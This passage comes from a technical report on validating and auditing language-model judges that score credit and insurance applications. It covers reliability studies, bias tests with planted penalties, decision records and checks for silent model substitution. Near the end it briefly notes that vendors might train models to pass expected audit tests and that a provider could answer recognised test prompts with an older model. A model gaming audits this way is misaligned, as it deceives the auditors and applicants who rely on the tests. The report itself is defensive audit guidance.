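| Colorado insurance rules | Governance regulation binding; 2023 test for life insurers was a draft | Group gaps, including those caused by severity | Random variation between runs |
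| New York circular letter | Regulator's interpretation of existing law | Group gaps after a material change | Random variation between runs |
| AI Act: accuracy and robustness | Applies from December 2, 2027 | Loss of accuracy; possibly different scores for the same file | Depends on the metric the provider chooses |
| AI Act: logs and documentation | Applies from December 2, 2027 | Helps trace changes of prompt, settings or version | The vendor can still retire the model |
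| AI Act: human oversight | Applies from December 2, 2027 | Doubtful scores in individual files | A constant error that reviewers cannot see |

A change in severity is the easiest instability to miss under these rules because it leaves the ranking of applicants intact and may widen group gaps too little to prompt an investigation. The rules also do not specifically address the prompt's wording and layout, so a lender that tests them does so mostly on its own initiative. A duty to rescore a fixed set of files after every change and report how many decisions differed would cover both problems without requiring access to the model's weights.

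## Tests before use

The main US and EU rules leave lenders to decide how to test a language-model judge. The model risk guidance that US regulators issued in April does not cover such judges, but a lender could borrow its approach to validation. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* describes that approach as focusing on conceptual soundness and on outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened.

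Take the invented lender whose scores average 65 with a standard deviation of 12, and whose cut-off is 60. It could run these tests in order, starting with the one that can end the project most cheaply:

| Test | Data | Statistic | Failure | Origin of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive validity | 10,000 finished loans, about 1,000 of them defaults | AUC compared with the scorecard's; calibration slope | AUC could be more than 0.02 below the scorecard's; slope outside 0.85 to 1.15 | Illustrative |
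| Reliability | 300 files, 8 wordings, 3 runs of each | Dependability, φ | Below 0.80; below 0.90 if nobody reviews the decisions | 0.80 from Sunkavalli; 0.90 illustrative |
| Scale and layout | 2,000 recent files | Share of decisions that flip, minus the share that flip on a plain rerun | More than 2 percentage points | Illustrative |
| Group treatment | 320 files, each with names from four groups | Average difference in score, with a 90% interval | Interval extends beyond 1 point, or the analysis often misses a planted 1-point penalty | Illustrative |
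| Shadow running | All applications for three months | Acceptance rate; share of unreadable replies | Acceptance rate more than 3 percentage points from plan; over 0.5% unreadable | Illustrative |

### Predicting repayment

The judge scores the original applications for finished loans, and the lender compares the scores with the borrowers' repayment records. The existing scorecard scores the same applications, which must not include any that the lender used to build it. An insurer would do the same with applications for old policies and the claims that followed.

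The usual statistic in credit risk is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compares AUCs with a paired DeLong test, which accounts for both models having scored the same borrowers. On its data, an AUC difference of 0.0094 was statistically significant and a difference of 0.0056 was not.

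The number of defaults largely determines how small a difference the lender can detect. Suppose that both models have an AUC of about 0.75, that 10% of borrowers default, and that the errors in the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.6. With 5,000 loans, the lender could usually rule out an AUC shortfall of 0.03. Ruling out a shortfall of 0.02 takes about 10,000 loans.

Datta and Prahallad (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 with a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* They used public records of credit card clients. The language model received 12 cases with known outcomes and then estimated the probability of default for 2,000 other clients. Its AUC was 0.719, compared with 0.733 for the regression and 0.790 for the random forest. The gap to the regression could be due to chance, but the gap to the random forest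 is too large for that.

The language model caught 47% of the defaulters and flagged about 20% of clients, while the random forest caught 37% and flagged 12%. Datta and Prahallad count the higher catch rate as a strength of the language model, but a lender could also catch more defaulters with the random forest by refusing people at a lower predicted risk.

They also added the language model's answers to the random forest's inputs, and the predictions did not improve. A lender can usefully run a similar check by fitting one equation that predicts outcomes from both the scorecard's score and the judge's score. If the judge's score does not improve the predictions, the lender would be paying for information it already has. The credit card records contained no free text, which is where a language model can add the most, so a lender whose applicants write letters might get a better result.

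Long files may be part of the difficulty. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of numbers and found that its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while the accuracy of eight conventional methods held steady or improved. Unlike the entries in a credit file, their columns were random mixtures of the original ones and had no meaning. When Datta and Prahallad cut each client's record from 23 facts to eight, the AUC was 0.723, almost the same as before.

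#### From score to probability

The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well scores separate defaulters from good payers. A lender that sets interest rates also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the borrowers assigned a 10% risk of default should default.

A judge's score of 78 is not a probability, so the lender first fits an equation that converts scores into default probabilities, using half of the loans. On the other half, it compares the predicted probability *p̂* with the actual probability *p* by fitting

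$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + g\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

Perfect predictions give an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *g* of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports slopes between 0.87 and 1.14 for a recalibrated conventional model on ten test samples, so a sound model could fail a much narrower pass range by chance.

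*CredWise* (2026) shows why a lender needs both measures. Its conventional model ranked borrowers usefully, with an AUC of 0.71 on loans from a later year. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), was 0.2157. Predicting the average default rate for every borrower would have scored 0.1327, so the model's raw probabilities were worse for pricing loans than that single rate. Calibration reduced the score to 0.1273, about 4% better than the constant prediction.

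#### Agreement with underwriters

Agreement with human underwriters cannot replace repayment data, because a judge can agree with them by repeating their mistakes. A judge can also agree closely with underwriters and still have faults they do not share. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on scoring language learners' writing, Kishore (2026) simulated scores from a model that rewarded long answers more than human markers did. The scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human marks and met the usual standards for agreement. The fault appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with answer length.

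A lender with repayment data can test directly whether the judge overrates long letters by adding letter length to the equation that predicts repayment from the judge's score. The judge overrates long letters if applicants who wrote more repaid less often than others with the same score.

### Data the model has not seen

A judge may predict well because its training text contained the test data. The credit card records that Datta and Prahallad used have been public since 2009. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) tested six older models on this dataset. In one test, they hid a fifth of the columns in a row and had each model choose the true values from five options. Five of the six models did significantly better than random guessing.

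Beating random guessing on a dataset's values does not necessarily mean that a model has seen the dataset, because it could do so just by knowing which values are common. Silvestri and colleagues point out that such a test also can never prove that a model has not seen a dataset. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that relied on public datasets and found that none had checked whether the model had already seen the data. It lists German Credit, a standard collection of loan files, among the datasets at high risk of this problem.

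Garnelo and Czarnecki used a simpler check. They removed every example of one category from the prompt, then tested cases from that category. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot label these cases correctly. The conventional methods scored zero, but the language model labeled the cases almost perfectly in two famous datasets. The check suits lending less well, because any language model could guess the missing category from the general knowledge that some borrowers default.

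A lender's own files are safer if it has never let a vendor train on them. Even then, hindsight can affect a model's answers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training text includes articles written after an event. A model asked how Kodak's shares would react to news of a government loan in 2020 may draw on reports that they surged. Similarly, a model could mark down a restaurant owner's application from January 2020 because its training text covers the pandemic that followed.

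*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* removed issue dates and addresses from its loan files partly to prevent this. Removing dates helps, but interest rates and incomes may still reveal roughly when someone applied. The most reliable test uses loans granted after the model's training cutoff, but those loans take years to mature.

The lender could use old files for the main comparison and check early arrears on newer loans, such as payments 90 days late within the first year. If the judge beats the scorecard on the old loans but not on the new ones, leakage is a possible reason.

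### A crossed study of wordings and runs

To measure reliability, the lender has the model score every file several times under each wording of the prompt. This crossed design comes from generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. The method divides the variance in scores among its sources, then predicts how reliable the scores would be with other combinations of wordings and runs.

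The score of applicant *a* under wording *p* on run *r* is

$$s_{apr} = \mu + A_a + P_p + (AP)_{ap} + e_{apr}$$

where *μ* is the overall average. *A<sub>a</sub>* is the applicant's real difference from it, and *P<sub>p</sub>* is a shift that the wording causes for everyone. *(AP)<sub>ap</sub>* is the wording's extra effect on that one applicant, and *e<sub>apr</sub>* is variation between runs.

The lender can estimate each part's variance from the scores. The spread among runs of the same file under the same wording gives the run variance. To estimate the prompt-by-applicant variance, the lender averages the runs for each file and wording, then subtracts each file's average and each wording's average. The estimate is the variance that remains, less a small allowance for run variation.

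Dependability with *n<sub>p</sub>* wordings and *n<sub>r</sub>* runs of each is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ap}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{n_p n_r}}$$

Suppose that the variances are 100 for applicants, 16 for prompts, 25 for prompt by applicant and 9 for runs:

| Scoring | Calculation | φ | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 100 / (100 + 16 + 25 + 9) | 0.67 | 7.1 |
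| One wording, five runs | 100 / (100 + 16 + 25 + 1.8) | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Five wordings, one run each | 100 / (100 + 3.2 + 5 + 1.8) | 0.91 | 3.2 |

Running each of five wordings once prevents far more wrongful rejections than running one wording five times, with the same number of runs. An applicant with a true score of 65 would miss the cut-off of 60 about 24% of the time with a single scoring. Running the same wording five times reduces that to 22%, while using five wordings reduces it to 6%.

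A lender that tests only one wording will miss the problem, because the wording's effect on each applicant stays the same on every run and looks like a real difference between applicants. The lender would calculate a reliability of (100 + 25)/(100 + 25 + 9), or 0.93. Similarly, in Kishore's simulation, which also varied the model, repeated runs of one setup agreed at 0.93, but its dependability was 0.67.

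Calibration removes the prompt variance of 16, which comes from shifts that are the same for every applicant. It does not remove the prompt-by-applicant variance of 25, so φ for one wording and one run rises only to 0.75.

These variances are invented, and studies of real scores differ on which source of error contributes most. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge whether replies were safe. Differences between the models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. A lender therefore can't use another study's figures. Messing recommends starting with a small crossed pilot of the settings that will vary in use. If the lender will use several models, it should add the model to the equation as another source of error.

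#### Choosing the wordings

The wordings must all describe the same task. Kishore advises fixing the rubric first and then varying features that should not matter, such as the order of its descriptions or the role the prompt assigns to the model. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent. The test will understate the judge's reliability if a version adds a criterion, and overstate it if the versions are nearly identical.

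Kishore suggests six to ten prompt wordings, because a variance estimated from a few is very uncertain. With eight wordings, an estimated prompt variance of 16 has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 66, and adding applicants hardly narrows it. The estimate of the prompt-by-applicant variance is much more precise, because every applicant contributes to it.

#### How much reliability is enough

Sunkavalli's threshold of 0.80 comes from essay grading, and Choi and colleagues accept 0.7 on a related measure. Reliability in practice can fall short of such thresholds. With two writing tasks and two raters, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.71 for AI raters and 0.81 for human raters. That coefficient excludes shifts that affect everyone's scores, so dependability, which includes them, would be no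 higher.

If the applicant variance is 100, a φ of 0.80 means a typical error of five points. The lender might accept this if people review every borderline file. Otherwise it could require a φ of 0.90, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.3 points. After choosing its wordings, the lender should repeat the repayment test with the averaged scores, because removing noise usually raises the AUC.

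### Decisions that flip at the cut-off

The lender changes the layout or output scale, scores the same files again and counts how many applicants get a different decision, a number that dependability does not show. It reports changes from acceptance to refusal separately from changes in the other direction, because the two can cancel out in the acceptance rate.

A change of scale also requires a new cut-off. The lender can use half of the files to find the cut-off that keeps the acceptance rate the same, then count how many decisions change in the other half.

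Some decisions flip even when nothing of substance has changed, so the lender needs a baseline flip rate. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured this rate with 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of the decisions flipped. The study then took cases from ten fields, including lending and insurance claims, and changed details that should not affect the decision. Changing names flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, and changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8%.

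The single baseline is too high for the steadiest models. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on only 1.3% of cases in total, so that rate could triple and still be below 5%. The lender should measure its own judge's baseline by rerunning the unchanged prompt, then subtract it from the flip rate after each change.

Basu and Chakraborty also state that 50 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true flip rate of 10% against the 5% baseline. The binomial formula gives a chance of about 38% for the test they describe, and reaching 80% takes about 180 cases. Estimating a flip rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 cases, which is why the plan calls for 2,000 files.

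The lender can find flips with fewer files by including extra close calls in the test sample. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) selects requests that the model approves in 25% to 75% of repeated decisions. Extra close calls inflate the sample's flip rate, so the lender has to weight each group's rate by its share of all applicants. If 10% of applicants are close calls and 30% of their decisions flip, compared with 2% for everyone else, the overall rate is 4.8%.

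If the judge fails its tests, the lender can use the model only to extract facts and make the decision with fixed rules. Basu and Chakraborty found that this reduced flips for seven of nine models. But it raised GPT-5.2's flip rate from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because that model extracted facts inconsistently. The lender would therefore have to test the new design too.

### Planting a penalty

For the group test, the lender swaps the names on each file and calculates the average difference in score. It separately compares the groups' acceptance rates, because a name swap doesn't capture other differences between them.

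Because a small test can miss a real bias, the lender chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, here one point, and passes the judge only if the whole 90% interval lies within one point of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used this kind of equivalence test on their hiring ratings. They had set a margin of 0.090 on a five-point scale, and the ratings passed narrowly, with an interval that extended to 0.084.

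If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}$$

files, where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between two copies of a file and *δ* is the margin. With an *s* of 6 points and a margin of 1, that is 308 files.

The lender then checks the test by adding a bias of known size to the scores. It subtracts one point from the score of every file with a name from one group, then gives the altered data to an analyst who does not know which group it penalized. With 320 files, the analysis should detect the penalty about nine times in ten. The lender can repeat this on many random samples from the same files and reject the test if it misses the penalty in more than 20% of them.

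A planted penalty should resemble a real one. If the judge almost always answers in multiples of five, a bias averaging one point would probably appear as a five-point drop for one applicant in five. Planting the penalty in that form also tests whether the analysis works on bunched scores.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted penalties only in their medical rankings, not in the lending data. A lender should plant them in its own data, because scores may vary more in one field than in another.

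### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the judge scores live applications while the lender or insurer still uses the scorecard to make decisions. Staff do not see the judge's scores, which might otherwise influence them.

Live applications expose problems that old files may not, such as crooked scans, missing payslips and vendor outages. The lender tracks the acceptance rate the judge would have produced and the share of the judge's replies that the parser cannot read. People also review a sample of the files on which the judge and the scorecard disagree. Once the loans mature, they provide test data that cannot have been in the model's training data, although applicants whom the scorecard refused have no repayment record.

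Afterwards, certain changes should trigger new tests:

| Trigger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or hosting service | All of them, beginning with a rescore of the anchor set |
| New rubric or instructions | Reliability, group treatment and calibration |
| New output format or parser | Scale and layout |
| New loan product or kind of applicant | Predictive validity and group treatment |
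| Anchor-set average moves by more than the tolerated shift | Calibration, then scale and layout |

#### How many files to rescore

The size of the anchor set depends on the smallest score shift the lender needs to detect. A shift of one point moves about 3% of all applicants across this lender's cut-off. If the lender can tolerate a change of three percentage points in its acceptance rate, it needs to detect a shift of one point.

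For an 80% chance of detecting a shift *δ*, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of files is about

$$m = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 s_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences between the old and new scores. In the essay audit by Sunkavalli, it ranged from 47 to 104 points out of 1,000 between versions, or 4.7 to 10.4 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Smallest shift that matters | Files if *s<sub>d</sub>* is 4.7 | Files if *s<sub>d</sub>* is 10.4 |
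|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7 | 34 |
| 2 points | 44 | 212 |
| 1 point | 174 | 848 |
| 0.5 points | 693 | 3,392 |

Detecting a shift half as large in the judge's scores takes four times as many test files. A lender with few applicants near its cut-off can tolerate a larger shift and so use a much smaller set. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three a year, so the lender should confirm an alarm on a second set of files before recalibrating.

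### The cost of testing

One objection to these tests is that they cost more than testing a scorecard. A scorecard returns the same output for the same file, so the lender doesn't need to test how prompt wording, repeated runs or output scales affect the result. A vendor also can't retire the scorecard and force the lender to start testing again.

The tests cost far more in staff time than in model calls, because people have to assemble old files, check that reworded prompts are equivalent and analyze the results. The plan needs about 134,000 calls, including those for a repeat of the repayment test with five wordings, a crossed study of 7,200 calls and four changes of scale or layout. At an assumed one cent a call, the total is about $1,340.

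The lender can limit the cost by dropping any judge that adds nothing to the scorecard in the first repayment test, which needs only one wording and 10,000 calls, or about $100. A pilot can also show where more calls would be wasted. On the safety benchmark that Messing studied, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error of the average result by 49% at nine times the original cost. The largest design cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%. These figures are for a benchmark's average, not individual applicants, but a lender is likely to get diminishing returns from extra runs too.

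*LendNova* (2026) describes a credit-risk system built on a language model. It argues that the system avoids costly steps in building conventional models and could save millions of dollars a year in a market the size of Canada. But the system's AUC was 3.63% below the industry baseline, and a lender would have to subtract the cost of the additional bad loans from those savings.

Whether testing pays depends largely on the lender's size. If a judge reduces the default rate from 10% to 9.5% and each default costs $5,000, a lender that makes 10,000 loans a year would save $250,000, which could easily pay for testing the judge and retesting each new version. A lender that makes 500 loans a year would save $12,500 and would probably do better to keep its scorecard.

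## Records and independent audit

Tests before use show how a judge performs on thousands of old files, but an auditor may need to find out what happened to a single file. If Maria Keller challenges the lender's refusal two years later, most of the evidence about her file will be gone unless the lender stored it when it made the decision.

### The record of one refusal

Suppose the lender refused Keller on December 4, 2026. This invented record would let an auditor follow the decision from her application to the notice she received:

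| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| File text | The exact text the model received, with the form and payslip it came from |
| Prompt | Full text of version 14, including the rubric and output format |
| Model | Name requested, name the service reported, hosting service, region and time of the request |
| Settings | Temperature 1; low reasoning effort; limit of 200 tokens |
| Raw output | `{"score": 69.6}` |
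| Parser | Version 3.2; rounded to 70; no need for the fallback, which is referral to a person |
| Calibration | Table of November 1, 2026; adds 2 points, for a final score of 72 |
| Cut-off | 75, with a referral band from 71 to 79 |
| Human action | Reviewer 18 saw the score, spent seven minutes on the file and confirmed the refusal |
| Notice | Reasons sent: credit score and savings |
| Tests behind the reasons | 20 runs of the unchanged file, with an average of 72 and five scores of 75 or more; 20 runs of each altered version |

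The last row shows that Keller reached the cut-off in a quarter of the repeat runs, which might embarrass the lender. Without that row, neither she nor an auditor could discover this once the model was no longer available.

The time of the request matters because a model's name may not identify the version. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. A lender that had recorded only "GPT-4o" could not have told which version scored an applicant that week.

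A lender's records should cover the parser, the code that extracts the verdict from the model's reply, because it can decide more cases than the model does. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), a small model compared pairs of answers 612 times. The parser rejected 188 of 306 replies under one wording of the instructions and 23 of 306 under a stricter wording, because the model had wrapped its verdict in formatting marks. At the first wording's rate, a lender that refused applicants whenever the parser rejected a reply would have turned away 61% of them for a reason unrelated to credit.

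### After the model has gone

Even with this record, an auditor may not be able to reproduce the 69.6. The vendor may have retired the version, and even if it is still available, a rerun at a temperature of 1 could give a different number.

An auditor can still recompute every step after the raw output: 69.6 rounds to 70, calibration adds 2, and 72 is below 75. To check the model's own step, the auditor has to rely on tests run at the time. The repeat runs show how the model usually scored Keller's file, and anchor-set scores from the same week show whether the judge was unusually harsh. Rescoring the file with a newer version is much weaker evidence, because severity shifted so much between versions in Sunkavalli's essay audit. If the lender ran an open model and kept the weights, software and settings, an auditor can repeat the original scoring.

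The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the record. The lender can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the record, and deposit it with an outside party on the day of the decision. If the record produces the same hash two years later, it is unchanged. The record could have been false from the start, so the auditor should also compare a sample of records with the vendor's invoices or request logs.

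### Retention and privacy

The record that protects Keller also contains her income, her debts and her explanation of why she needs money. If the lender uses a hosted model, the vendor may also hold a copy. Morrison Foerster lists data minimization, retention, deletion and vendor use among the privacy matters in the OCC's framework for examiners. The framework suggests reviewing them whenever the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

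Removing Keller's name and free text before storage would protect her privacy but prevent an auditor from checking whether her name or spelling affected the score. A better compromise is to keep the exact text under restricted access for as long as she can contest the decision, then delete it and keep the scores, versions and settings. In the United States, applicants generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that deletes everything after Regulation B's 25 months may destroy evidence that either side needs.

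Even after the text is deleted, Keller can use the hash to confirm that a copy she kept is what the lender scored. The lender should add a random string to the text before computing the hash, because otherwise someone could test guesses about her finances against the hash. The lender should also give Keller that string so that she can check her copy.

### Datasheets for judges

An auditor also needs a description of the judge. Yang and colleagues could not explain their debate results because the software had not saved the raw replies. They propose a minimal audit trail that includes how many replies the parser could read, what happened to the rest, and how verdicts change with the order and length of the answers. For a panel of judges, it also includes the correlation between their errors, and for a debate, every intermediate verdict.

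Usami and colleagues propose a datasheet of measurements. They borrow the term "dark current" from light sensors, which give a small signal even in darkness. A judge's dark current is how often it picks a winner between two answers that are identical or empty, although it could declare a tie. They also test pairs of answers that meet the same requirements in different words, and show each pair in both orders. The share of verdicts that name a winner is then

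$$F = S + P + \frac{O}{2}$$

where *S* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same text both times, *P* is the share in which it picks the same position both times, and *O* is the share in which it picks a winner in only one order. The first version of the study, in June, gave these results:

| Judge | Dark current | *F* | *S* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 100% | 3% | 97% |
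| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 99% | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 26% | 0% | 8% |

The first two judges have almost the same *F* for different reasons. Llama nearly always chose by position, while the smaller Qwen often preferred one wording. Telling the larger Qwen to declare more ties cut its *F* to zero, but also cut how often it detected a real advantage of one requirement from 94% to 50%. Usami and colleagues first concluded that such a prompt moves the judge's threshold without reducing its ability to tell answers apart, but they withdrew that claim in an expanded version.

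A lender could submit a blank application to check whether the judge scores missing data. If the judge returns 64 instead of an error, that score cannot come from any fact about an applicant.

This datasheet covers comparisons between answers, so it would not reveal that a judge scores everyone five points too low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which is about judges used in occupational research, comes closer to what a lender needs. It recommends reporting the direction and size of the average error, the full distribution of scores, and how many cases cross each of a range of possible thresholds.

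A reliability figure in a datasheet can also mislead. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated a standard reliability coefficient from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 short science answers. The coefficient was 0.522, but a scorer that made no mistakes would have got 0.523 on the same answers. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed from one another.

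Dependability (*φ*) has the same weakness. If a judge's errors have a variance of 50 and the applicants' true scores have a variance of 100, *φ* is 100/150, or 0.67. If the lender tests only files near the cut-off, whose true scores have a variance of 25, *φ* falls to 25/75, or 0.33, although the errors are no larger. A datasheet should therefore give the typical error in points and the spread of scores in the test files.

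Zhu also recommends reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each line of the rubric. Haiku credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and overlooked 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 rubric lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might have prevented many of the errors.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions instead of a set of measurements. The questions cover details such as the date of access and plans for retiring the judge, but also whether the concept should be measured at all, which can expose a badly conceived project that no error rate would reveal. However, a lender can answer many of the questions without having tested anything.

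### Outputs, logs and model internals

What an auditor can establish depends on the kind of access:

| Access | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How scores respond now to changes in wording, names or facts | What happened to past applicants |
| Logs | Whether the lender applied its own parser, calibration and cut-off, and how often reviewers overruled the judge | Which facts caused a score |
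| Model internals | Whether a concept such as gender can influence the model's answer | Whether it changed a particular applicant's decision |

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested the third kind of access partly on credit data. They gave four small open models the files of 1,000 German loan applicants and measured the probability each model assigned to "bad" credit. When they changed only the stated gender, Llama 3.1 8B's average probability was 0.7 percentage points lower for women than for men, a gap that an audit based on outputs might dismiss.

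They then removed gender from the files and changed it inside the model, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did with race. A steering vector is the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept. If *h* is the representation of a file at one layer, the altered version is

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

where *v* is the gender vector and *v̂* is the same vector scaled to length one. Subtracting *ρv̂* removes any gender signal already in the file, and *λ* adds a new one, from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine. The slope of the model's answer against *λ* measures how far the answer depends on gender. For Llama it was −5.1 percentage points, so a more feminine signal made a rating of bad credit less likely.

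The slope and the 0.7-point gap are not on the same scale, because *λ* covers the model's full range from masculine to feminine. A further test that used only the model's outputs is more convincing. The gap was 4.3 points with first names held exclusively by one sex, but fell to 1.3 points when the researchers also included names with up to about 10% of holders of the other sex. An auditor without access to the weights could therefore have found most of the effect, but only by choosing names exclusive to one sex.

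Steering changed the influence of other facts, such as credit history, less than inserting names did. Its measurements still varied. For Ministral 8B, vectors based on two different sets of texts gave slopes of −2.4 and −0.9. The method assumes that a single direction can represent gender, and it doesn't identify which words in a file trigger the effect. It also requires access to the model's weights, so a lender that rents a closed model can't use it.

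### Testing whether it is still the same model

An audit of a hosted model covers only the version that the auditor tested. OpenAI's older interface returned a "system fingerprint" that was supposed to identify the configuration behind each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from March to May 2026 by sending the same prompt to six model names. Even the steadiest pinned version returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its replies.

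These fingerprints are poor identifiers, but a change in fingerprint does not prove that the answers changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected no change in one pinned version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. The same version later returned 129 fingerprints in the 2026 study. The two studies cover different periods, but much of the variation in fingerprints may come from harmless changes in hardware or software.

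Their test sends the single letter "x" many times and records the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens. It then calculates the average difference between two periods,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

where *ā<sub>i</sub>* and *b̄<sub>i</sub>* are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the first and second periods. The researchers shuffle the results between the periods to see how large *S* would be by chance. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

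Over more than four months, they monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models hosted by other companies. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace supplied log-probabilities.

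Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without log-probabilities. They use prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely, so a tiny change in the model can noticeably alter how often each token appears. To find them, they send each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. The prompts are specific to each model, and an auditor may have to find new ones after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for all services.

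A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by running the advertised model locally and measuring how surprising each reply is under it:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the surprise of token *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability), and *H<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² are the average and variance of the surprise that the model itself would produce at that point. The method adjusts for the provider's temperature and similar settings, then counts replies with a *z* above 3.

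With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests on any of 26 honest services. But it detected nothing in one setup, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. That case would matter a great deal to a lender, because consecutive releases can differ in how severely they score applicants. The method also works only for models whose weights the auditor has.

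Stronger proof of which model produced a reply requires the provider's help. The provider could run the model in protected hardware that signs each reply together with a code identifying the exact weights and settings. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this the more robust solution, but providers lack the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale.

None of these tests shows whether applicants' scores have changed, but a lender can rescore its anchor set when one of the inexpensive tests indicates that the model has changed. A provider that recognized the test prompts could answer them with the old model, so an auditor should mix them with ordinary requests.

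### Who could audit

Internal auditors have the widest access to the prompt, logs and reviewers, and can check records every month. They are independent of the team that built the judge but still work for the lender. Their reports help find mistakes but give outsiders little reason for confidence.

An audit firm hired by the lender brings experience from other lenders, but it sees only what its contract allows, and it has an incentive to please the lender because it wants to be hired again. Fixed terms and a duty to publish the results would weaken that incentive, and having a regulator choose the firm would weaken it further. Even a frank auditor may lack the power to change anything, as the Upstart case showed.

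Regulators can demand records without the lender's consent. They can also compare lenders that use the same model, and might notice that all of them refuse the same people. But regulators have limited staff time, since they oversee many banks and language-model judges are a small part of the job. Researchers can publish what they find, but they have a reason to prefer striking results, and they usually test a model with their own prompt, which may produce different results from the lender's.

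Only the vendor can inspect a closed model, but a lender can still audit the model's behavior by sending altered files, rescoring anchors, and running the identity tests that don't require access to the weights. Before signing the contract, the lender can also negotiate for log-probabilities, notice of changes, and access to an old version for long enough to compare it with its replacement. A small lender has little bargaining power with a large vendor, so several lenders might have to negotiate together or use an open model.

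### Should independent audits be mandatory?

One reason to require audits by law is that an applicant sees only one refusal and cannot tell whether the judge scores everyone harshly. Lenders have little reason to look for wrongful refusals, and if audits are voluntary, lenders that expect to fail will avoid them. A common requirement would also produce results that applicants, investors and regulators could compare.

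Cost is the most concrete objection. Suppose an auditor reconstructs *n* randomly chosen refusals and finds no faults. The true fault rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 files. At half an hour each and an assumed $200 an hour, that costs $30,000. A lender that makes 10,000 loans a year could afford it from the $250,000 gain in the earlier example, but one that makes 500 loans would gain only $12,500.

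Other critics might say that a mandatory audit would give false assurance. There is no agreed limit on acceptable error, and the vendor's next update can make an approval obsolete. Usami and colleagues warn that people may mistake an audit for certification and use it to justify automating decisions. Cyberey and colleagues add that vendors may train models to pass the tests they expect. Auditors would also see people's private files without their consent.

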